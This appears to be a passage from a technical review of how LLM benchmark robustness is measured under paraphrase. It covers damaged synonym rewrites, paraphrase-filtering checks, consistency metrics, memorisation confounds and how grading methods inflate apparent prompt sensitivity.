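For 21 of the 23 models, *c* lies between 0.15 and 0.24. The other two, Gemma 3 270M and Llama 3.2 1B, scored too low for the calculation to be meaningful. Across the 21 models, the largest drop is almost four times the smallest, but the largest *c* is only 1.6 times the smallest. A fixed share of unanswerable questions would explain much of the difference in drops between models.

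It would not account for all of it. The average *c* is about 0.17 for the eleven models above 75% accuracy and 0.21 for the ten below. The stronger models may be able to work out what some damaged questions mean, as a person could with "Ladder of necessities", or the weaker models may also lose points on questions that are still sound, which would be real brittleness.

This difference reverses the finding about size. Among the 15 open-weight models for which *c* can be calculated, its correlation with the logarithm of model size is about −0.7, so larger models lost more points but a smaller share of their score above chance. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models also lost less on SQuAD and AMEGA, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67, so the three datasets may agree. This holds whether or not any questions were damaged, because it depends only on a guessing model still scoring 25%.

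This doesn't prove that Llama damaged a sixth of MMLU. The same formula would hold if every question were still sound but odd wording made a model fail to recall the relevant fact 18% of the time, whatever the fact, and then guess. The estimate of *c* also depends on the assumption that models guess. If a rewrite makes a wrong option look right, a strong model may choose that option every time, and damage to 12% of the questions would then be enough to explain Llama 3.3 70B's loss.

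Memorization could produce a similar pattern. MMLU is public, so models may have seen its questions in training, and rewording would take away that advantage. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions. The two strongest of their six models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, lost the most accuracy, 13.5 and 13.6 points. The researchers attribute this to reliance on familiar surface patterns, but damaged questions would also have lowered the strongest models' scores the most. They report no human check either. DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, scored 29% on the original questions, which suggests a fault in the grading. The study is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

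### Evidence that would settle it

One useful test is whether two models fail on the same questions, counting only those that both answered correctly before the rewrite. If damage is the only cause of failure and the models guess independently, the second model will fail on about 75% of the questions the first one failed, because it has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of them right. If each model has its own weak spots and *c* is 0.17, the second will fail on only about 13% of them.

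Low overlap between different models' flips would rule out damage as the main cause, but high overlap would be harder to interpret, since a strange synonym might confuse every model and still be clear to an expert. High overlap would still be a notable contrast with adding irrelevant text, where different models' flips show little correlation.

The other test is a human audit, in which people who know the subject would read a random sample of the rewritten questions and judge whether the gold label is still the one best answer. If 18% of the questions are damaged, a sample of about 230 would be enough to estimate that share to within 5 points. Anyone could do this, because Kostić and colleagues have released their rewritten datasets, and the lists of replaced words would speed up the work. The auditor would then recalculate the accuracy drop on the questions that passed. A drop that stayed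 near 8 points would mean the models are that sensitive to vocabulary, while a drop of only 1 or 2 would mean that damaged questions caused most of the original result.

### Kinds of damage

The five examples below show what an auditor needs to look for. The first comes from the Maslow question. The next two come from *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026), a benchmark of questions about simulated scientific data. The last two are invented.

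| Kind of damage | Original | Rewrite | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost technical term | "Expectancy-value" | "Anticipation-benefit" | The name of the theory is gone |
| Changed quantifier or negation | Oscillations died out after at most 269.3 seconds | Oscillations had not died out within 269.3 seconds | The question now covers the opposite cases |
| Dropped condition | Use a chi-square test at the 0.01 level | Use the 0.01 level | Another statistical test might give another answer |
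| Added hint | Which planet has the shortest year? | Which planet, the closest to the Sun, has the shortest year? | The rewrite gives a clue to the answer |
| New ambiguity | Which planet has the shortest year? | Which planet has the shortest period? | "Period" could mean the length of a day, and if the options are Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth, the answer would then be Earth |

Ordinary synonyms can also reverse a sentence's meaning. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing robustness, lists "doubt" as a synonym for "suspect". The words are synonyms in some sentences, but "I suspect he lied" and "I doubt he lied" have opposite meanings.

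Four of these kinds usually lower accuracy and so exaggerate brittleness, while added hints raise accuracy. In a set of rewrites with both faults, the two effects could nearly cancel out, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the rewrites are free of faults.

### Audits of paraphrases

Bentham and Srikumar's study is the most informative because it measured both the quality of the paraphrases and the accuracy of the models. Their software generates questions from templates, such as a request for the median of one variable in the rows that meet several conditions, and computes the correct answers. Three models then rewrote the questions in language a researcher would more naturally use. Bentham and Srikumar compared each model's paraphrases of 50 sampled questions with the originals by hand. They also tested five models on 500 questions in the template wording and all three paraphrases.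 The last three columns show how many points three of those five models lost compared with the template wording.

| Paraphrasing model | Same meaning | Fluent | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 100% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 94% | 6.2 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 96% | 10.1 | 15.9 | 1.5 |

Claude looks very brittle when tested only with Gemma's paraphrases, but almost unaffected with GPT-OSS's. Gemma, the weakest model in the table, started at 24.2% and lost little with any wording. Damaged questions would produce this pattern, and memorization can't explain it, because the software generated the questions for the benchmark.

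Only a check of meaning would have exposed the problem. Gemma's paraphrases were nearly as fluent as GPT-OSS's, and Gemma, the largest of the three paraphrasing models, damaged the most questions. With a sample of only 50, the 95% interval around Gemma's 62% runs from about 48% to 74%, so the order of Gemma and Qwen is uncertain. GPT-OSS's interval, 87% to 99%, does not overlap Gemma's. Bentham and Srikumar sensibly chose not to average the results over the three paraphrasing models.

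*FLUKE* tested models after people had screened out the bad edits. GPT-4o edited texts from four tasks: sentiment analysis, spotting contradictions in dialogue, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and finding names. Four crowdworkers judged each edit, and the researchers discarded any that a majority did not accept. This left only 75% of the edits that replaced a word with a related word or idiom, and 76% of the changes between active and passive. On the remaining word replacements, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 lost an average of about 0.6 points across the four tasks, on a scale that gives slightly more weight to losses by accurate models.

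That is far below 7.72, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. *FLUKE* usually changed one word or phrase per text, tested only about 100 texts per task, and used tasks that seldom depend on technical terms. The crowdworkers also rejected edits that failed to make the requested change, so the 25% rejection rate doesn't mean that GPT-4o damaged a quarter of the texts.

Otmakhova and colleagues added a second check for the edits most likely to change the correct answer. They had new annotators do the task on the edited texts and compared their answers with the original labels. Adding a negation changed the label in 53% of the sentiment texts. This check is better than asking whether two texts mean the same thing, because a small shift in meaning may not affect the answer, while a single "not" may reverse it. On MMLU it would be expensive, because the annotators would have to be able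 to answer the original questions.

Brittlebench, which includes MMLU, offers a closer comparison, since its paraphrases lower most models' scores by less than a point. Romanou and colleagues had people rate paraphrases on a five-point scale and mixed in deliberately faulty ones to see whether the raters would notice. GPT-4o also rated them and agreed substantially with the human raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.68 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Together with Bentham and Srikumar's results, these findings make it likely that damage to the questions caused a good part of the synonym drop on MMLU, though nobody has measured how much.

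### Whether to check by hand

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2024, that testers don't need to check paraphrases manually. They had checked about 5,000 automatic paraphrases themselves and judged 90% correct for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of more difficult ones. Removing the faulty paraphrases left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

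But they paraphrased instructions, such as "Write a word that excludes the letter", and left the questions alone. Each task had around 200 instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores or took the best one. A few bad instructions have little effect on the average and almost none on the maximum. A bad instruction also tends to fail on every question, which makes it easy to spot. A damaged question produces only one wrong answer among thousands, which looks the same as brittleness.

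A stable ranking is also poor evidence that damage is harmless. Suppose a tenth of the instructions are so faulty that every model scores zero on them. A model that would have averaged 60% now averages 54%, and one that would have averaged 50% averages 45%. The order is the same, but both scores are too low. Mizrahi and colleagues' advice is therefore reasonable for ranking models by their average over many instructions, but it doesn't apply to a brittleness benchmark, which measures the size of the drop.

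In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks, including MMLU. As precautions, they left the answer options unchanged and told GPT-4o mini, which wrote the paraphrases, to avoid negations. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrased questions. The model rankings on all six benchmarks stayed close to the originals, with tau above 0.9.

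Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases only through the models' behavior. The models gave more distinct answers as they saw more paraphrases of a question, which the researchers took as a sign that the paraphrases varied the wording and kept the meaning. But the number of distinct answers can't fall as answers accumulate, and damaged paraphrases would raise it too. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase of each question, which suggests the two sets were about equally good or equally bad. The researchers acknowledge that the paraphrases still need manual checks.

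Checking 15,858 rewritten questions by hand is impractical, so some testers use a model as the judge. Automatic checks can work well. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed with its automatic check on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. The pass mark also matters. For *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, GPT-5.4 rated about 50 pairs per type of edit on a scale of 1 to 5. Only scores of 1 and 2 counted as failures, so a pair could pass with a 3, which meant that a parameter or constraint had become ambiguous. On a question with one gold label, that ambiguity is enough to make a correct answer count as wrong.

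## Filtered paraphrases: steady accuracy, changing answers

A tester with thousands of paraphrases can check them automatically instead of reading them all, and discard those that fail. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for four datasets and tested 13 models on the remaining paraphrases. The models' accuracy changed little, but many of their individual answers changed. On one dataset, faulty paraphrases that passed the checks may explain much of the drop in accuracy.

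### From question to accepted paraphrase

The study used 1,129 questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500 (harder math problems). Models had to write an answer instead of choosing an option, so a guess was seldom right. The paraphrases went through five steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question several times. Each prompt included either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or inquisitive.
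2. Software counted the words a paraphrase shared with the original, divided by the length of the shorter text, and rejected any paraphrase that scored 0.8 or more.
3. GPT-4.1 mini answered yes or no to whether the two texts had the same meaning, with no constraints added or removed.
4. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, compared the pair in both directions. Both scores had to reach 0.75.
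5. Five people judged whether the two questions in about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing.

On GSM8K, an average of 8.44 paraphrases per question survived the automatic checks.

### What the checks catch and miss

The overlap rule removes near-copies because they would make a model look steadier than it is. "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?" shares three of the six words in "Which planet has the shortest year?", so it scores 0.5 and passes. "Which planet does not have the shortest year?" shares five of the six, so it scores 0.83 and fails. The rule removes some simple reversals of meaning by accident, but it misses those that also change other wording. It also keeps only the heavier rewrites, which probably leave more room for mistakes.

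Many testers rely on a similarity score instead. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the software measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This score, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why a sentence and its negation can score high. Reversing an instruction usually changes only a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In Frias's examples, reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and full restatements only 6%. A score that depends mostly on wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original than the restatement.

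An instruction to withhold a study drug from certain participants had a similarity of 0.96 to an instruction to administer it. The audited filter, taken from a working system, flagged anything below 0.60 and caught none of 56 changes of meaning. In a similar case from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "very well" added and 0.98 to its negation. Some embedding models separated reversals from paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, but Frias found no single cutoff that worked well.

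The entailment check is meant to catch rewrites that drop a condition. "Ana bought three red apples" entails "Ana bought three apples", but not the other way round, so testing both directions should catch the missing word. However, entailment models learn mainly from pairs of statements, and a question is neither true nor false. Frias tried an entailment model in place of the similarity filter and measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a faithful rewrite above a faulty one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.83 on one set of texts but 0.53 on a second set written separately. The second set had only 40 pairs, and the interval for its score runs from 0.36 to 0.71.

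For math problems, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) adds a simple rule that the paraphrase must contain exactly the same numbers as the original. If it doesn't, the software requests another. This rule catches a changed quantity but misses two swapped quantities, such as when Ana's 12 apples and Ben's 5 become Ana's 5 and Ben's 12.

The model judge can in principle catch all these faults, but GPT-4.1 mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases. If it misreads a question while rewriting it, it may well make the same mistake while judging the result. It also helped grade the answers and was one of the 13 models tested. These roles gave it no visible advantage, since its average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.3 points, compared with 4.3 for the full-size GPT-4.1.

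Model judges also accept wordy, indirect paraphrases. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) looked for paraphrases that make image models mark the wrong part of a picture. They give the example of a rewrite that replaced "the youngest person" with whoever would be nearest the beginning if everyone were "lined up in order of birth". This paraphrase is also wrong, because the first person in order of birth is the oldest.

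The team labeled 310 pairs by hand. Of the paraphrases that Qwen3-32B accepted with a simple prompt, only 48% were valid. A more detailed prompt, a similarity cutoff and a punctuation rule raised this to 67%. Llama-3.1-Nemotron reached 63% with the simple prompt, but it rejected about a third of the valid paraphrases. The valid share should be higher for ordinary paraphrases, because this sample came from methods designed to make models fail, and the researchers counted even a changed capital letter as a fault.

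A tester can also combine judges. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, used two. Each judge checked that a paraphrase kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The study dropped a paraphrase if either judge rejected it on any point. The researchers then read 50 of the accepted paraphrases and found no changes of meaning. This is a good result, but it is still compatible with a fault rate of almost 6%.

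### Scoring a set of answers

Each question has several paraphrases, so the unit of analysis is the set made up of the original question and all its accepted paraphrases. Graders labeled each answer to SimpleQA and TruthfulQA as right, wrong or not attempted. The majority label is the most common label among the answers to a set. The last column shows GPT-4.1's results on TruthfulQA.

| Metric | What it counts | GPT-4.1 |
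|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Questions where the original's label differs from the majority label | 9.1% |
| Loss rate | Right originals whose majority label is not "right" | 5.8% |
| Recovery rate | Other originals whose majority label is "right" | 13.5% |
| Conflict share | Sets with at least two different labels | 21% or 30% |
| All-versions accuracy | Questions answered correctly in every version | 58.5% |
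| Any-version accuracy | Questions answered correctly in at least one version | 85.7% |

The conflict share has two values because the main table gives 21.0%, while the figures in a more detailed table work out to about 30%. The tables also give two values for GPT-4.1's all-versions accuracy on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%. The 70.0% figure fits better. Any-version accuracy on GSM8K is 96.5%, so 26.5% of sets would contain both right and wrong answers, which matches the conflict share in the detailed table.

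These metrics compare only whether answers are correct or incorrect, so they count two different wrong answers as agreement. If you draw two versions of a GSM8K problem at random, Qwen-3 0.6B gets one right and the other wrong 23% of the time, but gives different numbers 42% of the time.

### Small changes in accuracy, many changed labels

Across all 13 models and four datasets, average accuracy over the versions stayed within 7.3 points of accuracy on the originals, and usually within 5. Mismatch reached 23%. Here are five of the models on TruthfulQA:

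| Model | Original accuracy | Average over versions | Majority accuracy | Mismatch | All versions | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 13.7 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 16.4 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 17.2 | 13.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 7.0 | 37.4 |

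The bottom row shows the study's most striking result, a mismatch of 23.12% with no change in accuracy. The published rates imply that 22 of the 385 questions went from right to not right and 22 went the other way, so the gains and losses, which together make up 11.4% of the questions, cancel out. The other 45 changes, or 11.7%, were between a wrong answer and no attempt. Only about half of the mismatch therefore consists of changes in correctness, though users may also care whether a model gives a wrong answer or none at all.

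On SimpleQA, most changes are of this kind. About three quarters of GPT-3.5's 21.8% mismatch came from switches between wrong answers and no attempt. Llama 3.1 8B looks very steady, with a mismatch of 2.6%, but it declined to answer 96% of the questions.

Larger Qwen-3 models changed their answers less on average, and reasoning at length before answering also reduced the changes. SimpleQA was again an exception, with reasoning increasing mismatch for four of the six model sizes.

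Any-version accuracy is always at least as high as original accuracy. Faghih and colleagues interpret the difference as knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve, because a model is unlikely to guess a name or number correctly. This argument is fair for SimpleQA and GSM8K but weaker for TruthfulQA, where a model may only have to judge whether a popular belief is true.

In a test of this idea, seven models paraphrased each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six gave more right answers, but most of those six also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. Paraphrasing mainly made it decline fewer questions, so its extra right answers are poor evidence of better retrieval.

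The newest commercial model in the study, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025, but the pattern also appears in more recent work. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems answered questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet 8% to 23% of the answers changed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts. But it compared overall rates, which, like accuracy, can stay steady while individual choices change in both directions.

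### More paraphrases, more conflict

The conflict share depends on how many paraphrases the tester uses. Suppose each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of getting a different label from the original. With one paraphrase, 5% of the sets contain a conflict. With five, the share is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

With 8.44 paraphrases, the average on GSM8K, it would be about 35%. The model is equally steady in all three cases.

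In practice, changed answers cluster on difficult questions, so the share grows more slowly than this. Lunardi and colleagues found that it still grows. Across the original and five paraphrases, the models they tested gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write paraphrases that expose errors, reports failures on a single paraphrase separately from failures on at least one of five. Other studies could easily report both figures.

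All-versions and any-version accuracy also depend on the number of versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each version would answer all six versions correctly 74% of the time, but all ten only 60%. Filtering makes this worse because it leaves some questions with more paraphrases than others. A stricter filter also lowers the conflict share just by leaving fewer paraphrases, even if all the ones it removes were sound. A tester who reports these figures should use the same number of paraphrases for every question and state that number.

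A pairwise measure avoids the problem. Faghih and colleagues calculate the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a question get different labels, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. When the labels are right and wrong, this equals the 2*p*(1 − *p*) from Brittlebench. The formula allows the same version to be drawn twice, so it gives too low a score for small sets. For example, two versions with different labels score 0.5, but they should score 1 because the only possible pair disagrees. Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of versions, corrects this and makes the expected value independent of *n*.

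The majority label has the opposite weakness. If the model answers the original question correctly but fails on four of ten versions, the question still counts as a match. Mismatch therefore misses scattered failures that a user who sends only one wording could encounter.

### The drop on GSM8K

On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for every model, from Qwen-3 0.6B (63% on the original problems) to GPT-4.1 mini (95%). Mismatch varied far more, from 2.7% to 17.7%. If brittleness caused the drop, models with low mismatch should have lost much less accuracy. The losses were similar for weak and strong models, which suggests that the paraphrases caused part of the drop.

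The results of the human check are consistent with this. According to the study's Appendix C, annotators agreed with the automatic checks 98.0% of the time on TruthfulQA, 96.9% on SimpleQA, 94.6% on MATH-500 and 92.4% on GSM8K. The appendix doesn't specify whether the sample included rejected paraphrases, but it cites the figures as evidence that the retained ones are sound, which suggests that the annotators saw only those. In that case, 7.6% of the accepted GSM8K paraphrases were not exactly equivalent to the original questions. With 380 pairs, the 95% interval is about 5% to 10%.

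A damaged GSM8K problem has no answer options to guess from, so the expected drop in accuracy is roughly the share of damaged paraphrases times the model's accuracy. For a model at 94%, damage to 7.6% of the paraphrases would lower accuracy by 7.1 points. For each model, the table gives the share of damaged paraphrases needed to explain its whole drop, and its mismatch before and after a stricter check.

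| Model | Original accuracy | Drop in average | Drop in majority | Damage needed | Mismatch | Mismatch, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.9 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 5.6% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.7% | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 4.6% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 93.2 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 6.8% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6 | 3.3 | −1.5 | 4.1% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
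| Llama 3 8B | 77.8 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 8.2% | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 7.0% | 17.7 | 18.8 |

Across the 13 models, the damage needed to explain the drop ranges from 4.1% to 8.2%. This falls within the interval from the human check for eleven models and slightly below it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. Damage could therefore account for most or all of the drop, but it may account for less, because a paraphrase can change a question's meaning slightly without changing the correct answer.

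In the same appendix, Faghih and colleagues address this objection by requiring a second judge to approve each GSM8K paraphrase. The average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4 mini, so two capable judges differed widely in which paraphrases they accepted as equivalent. Agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. Mismatch remained, and the researchers conclude that loose filtering did not cause the instability.

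This is convincing for the weaker models, because mismatch for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-3 0.6B barely moved or rose slightly. But adding GPT-5 cut GPT-4.1's mismatch by about a third and GPT-4.1 mini's by half, so damage may have caused a good part of the little instability the strongest models showed. The counts are low, since GPT-4.1 had only 30 mismatches in 970 questions before GPT-5 was added.

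The stricter check provides less evidence about the drop in average accuracy. The results table in the appendix covers only the majority label and mismatch, and damage to one paraphrase in a set of eight has little effect on a majority vote. Average accuracy appears only in a plot, which the researchers describe as qualitatively unchanged. The exact figures would be more useful, because if damage is the main cause, GPT-4.1's drop should have shrunk from 4.3 points to about 2.

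Damage is easy to look for by hand in MATH-500. With reasoning turned on, Qwen-3 8B and 32B solved every original problem but averaged about 97% over all versions. Someone could read the few dozen paraphrases they failed and check whether the problems were still the same.

### Whether a drop reveals memorized questions

Some researchers attribute such drops to memorization, since a model that saw a question in training may lose that advantage when the question is reworded. If they are right, a paraphrase test would detect contamination (test questions in the training data) without access to that data.

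Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested this with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 ARC science questions. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, which Navarro Carranza takes to mean that high scores may partly reflect memorization or reliance on surface patterns. But the automatic checks only confirmed that each paraphrase was non-empty, long enough and different from the original, and a manual inspection found some that had added or lost information. The design also prevents a comparison of the two models. Mistral had the largest drop, but only Mistral answered Qwen's paraphrases, so the cause could be either the model or the paraphrases.

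Lunardi and colleagues found that more models did worse on the paraphrases of older benchmarks than of newer ones. This may be because older benchmarks have had longer to leak into training data. The correlation was −0.33 across six benchmarks, and with so few it would have to reach about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers rightly call their explanation a conjecture.

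Reddy M and Karmakar tried to measure memorization directly. They hid either a word in an MMLU question or one of its wrong options, and asked the model to restore it. By this test, GPT-4o had memorized 72.9% of the questions and Qwen3-235B 73.7%. On reworded questions, however, Qwen lost 13.5 points and GPT-4o gained 8.9. The two models should have lost similar amounts if memorization caused the drop. Neither test isolates memorization, because GPT-4o may have benefited from having written the paraphrases, and a model can often guess a missing word from context.

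*SPENCE* (2026) uses a more refined version of the test on models that turn questions into database queries. It ranks each question's paraphrases by how far their syntax is from the original, and treats a fall in accuracy with distance as a possible sign of contamination. The same fall could also occur if the model is brittle but has never seen the test questions, or if the more distant paraphrases are less faithful to the original.

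Faghih and colleagues argue against the memorization explanation because answers flip in both directions. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 lost 17 questions it had originally answered correctly and gained 13 it had missed. Remembering the original wording can't explain the gains, so something else must change answers, either sensitivity to wording or random variation between calls, which the study did not measure separately. Memorization could still contribute to the losses. The counts also come from majority labels. GPT-4.1's majority accuracy fell by only 0.4 points while its average accuracy fell by 4.3, so the near balance between gains and losses leaves most of the average drop unexplained.

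The test can also miss contamination, because the benefit of having seen a question often survives rewording. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked that ten models had not already seen five benchmarks, then deliberately trained the models on them. They then rewrote the questions in 20 ways, including synonyms, changed syntax, typos and translation. No single method was significantly better on all five benchmarks at removing the advantage than leaving the questions unchanged.

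A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a contaminated model scores 90% on the original questions and 80% on rewritten ones. The rewriting may have removed the whole advantage if the model would have scored 80% without contamination, but most of the advantage remains if it would have scored 60%. Equal totals can also hide changes in which questions a model gets right, so Sun and colleagues compare marks question by question. Their "fidelity" is the share of questions on which the uncontaminated model's mark stays the same after rewriting. Their "resistance" is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same mark before and after contamination.

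Exposure to a benchmark's problems can raise a model's accuracy even if the model has never seen their exact wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained Olmo 3 on reworded equivalents of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on the original versions of those problems, and by just as much on the other half. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that still solved an apparently memorized problem after rephrasing, so a paraphrase test would have counted the model as robust. The model also solved the problem when the prompt contained only a few keywords.

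A better test would include a control set of questions that the model can't have seen. Sun and colleagues used RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, for this reason. A tester could paraphrase an old benchmark and a new one of similar difficulty, using the same paraphrasing model and filters, then compare the drops in accuracy. If accuracy fell by 6 points on the old questions and 5 on the new ones, memorization would explain about one point of the drop on the old questions, provided that the paraphraser damaged both sets equally often.

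## Twelve prompt templates, two ways of grading

A damaged question or a grader that fails to recognize a right answer can make a model look brittle when it isn't. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the published evidence for prompt sensitivity comes from such graders. They put the same questions to seven models in twelve prompt templates and graded the replies both by fixed rules and with another language model as the judge. When the language model graded, most of the variation in accuracy disappeared, but many individual answers still changed between right and wrong.

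### The templates

A template is the text around a question, such as the instruction, the labels on the options and the request for an answer. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. For the multiple-choice tests, eight templates label the options with letters and four with numbers. Some ask for an answer in fixed wording, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", while others end with "Response:" and don't specify the wording. The questions and options stay the same, so they can't be damaged in the way synonyms damaged MMLU.

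The four open-weight models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B. The other three models are GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The three multiple-choice benchmarks are ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA (elementary science) and the Diamond subset of GPQA. The other three benchmarks, NarrativeQA (questions about novels and film scripts), MATH and SimpleQA, require a written answer.

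### How each grader works

For the multiple-choice tests, the fixed rule was option log-likelihood. Without having the model write anything, the software looks up the probability the model gives to each option as the next piece of text and takes the most probable option as the answer. Suppose the template for the planet question specifies the format "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that is about to write "I have chosen option B" might give a probability of 0.98 to "I", 0.002 to "A" and 0.001 to "B". The software compares only the options, picks A and marks the model wrong. Small technical choices also matter, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that studies differ in how they handle the space before the letter. The method also requires probabilities that many commercial APIs don't return, so Hua and colleagues could apply it only to the four open-weight models.

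A black-box test has to work from the written reply, usually with pattern extraction, in which a rule searches the text for an answer. All five replies below correctly choose Mercury, option B:

| Reply | Reply must be one letter | Letter after "answer is" | Last letter standing alone | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Right | Not found | Right | Right |
| The answer is B. | Not found | Right | Right | Right |
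| I have chosen option B | Not found | Not found | Right | Right |
| Option [Mercury] | Not found | Not found | Not found | Right |
| B, which is nearer the Sun than A | Not found | Not found | Wrong (A) | Right |

A template that changes the form of the reply can therefore change the score without changing the answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports a case in which a rule that took the last letter as the answer picked up the "C" of a unit of measurement in the option's text. The failures also vary by model. In *ABCD* (2026), the first of several patterns found an answer in more than 95% of most models' outputs, but in 70% to 80% of two DeepSeek models' outputs.

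NarrativeQA has no answer options, so its rule measures word overlap with the gold label using F1, after lowercasing the text and removing punctuation and articles. "Fifty years" scores only 0.5 against "50 years". A full sentence also loses credit. If the gold label is "Mercury", the reply "The planet is Mercury" scores 0.5 because two of the three words left after dropping "The" are extra.

For MATH, the rule extracts the final answer from a marked box and uses the algebra software SymPy to check whether it is mathematically equivalent to the gold label. For example, 1/2 matches 0.5, and *x* + 1 matches 1 + *x*.

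The model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the gold label and the reply. It was told to ignore any explanation and decide whether the final answer matched the gold label.

### What changed under the judge

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy by log-likelihood ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Guessing would also score 25%, so under the worst template log-likelihood scoring measured nothing about what Gemma knew. When the judge graded the answers, Gemma averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

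The rankings of the models also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, using the same models for both graders:

| Benchmark | Models | Fixed rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open-weight | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open-weight | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open-weight | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
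| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The remaining instability on ARC is minor. When two adjacent models in a ranking of four swap places, the correlation drops to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 would result if two models swapped in about 40% of template pairs and nothing else moved. Llama and Ministral, which are 0.9 points apart, could easily do that. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking still varied across templates when the judge graded the answers. Including the commercial models raises that correlation from 0.50 to 0.90, probably because they score well above the open-weight models and so keep their places.

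On MATH, the rules graded answers as well as the judge did, which suggests that good rules can be enough. But MATH was an easier test of the rules. Its prompts included worked examples, which showed the model what form the answer should take, and its templates differed only in headings such as "Problem" and "Task" and in the choice of examples.

The multiple-choice results compare the judge only with log-likelihood, so they don't show how much sensitivity a careful pattern extractor would add. The closest evidence is that a crude text rule did badly on NarrativeQA and a good one did well on MATH.

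### Steady averages, changing marks

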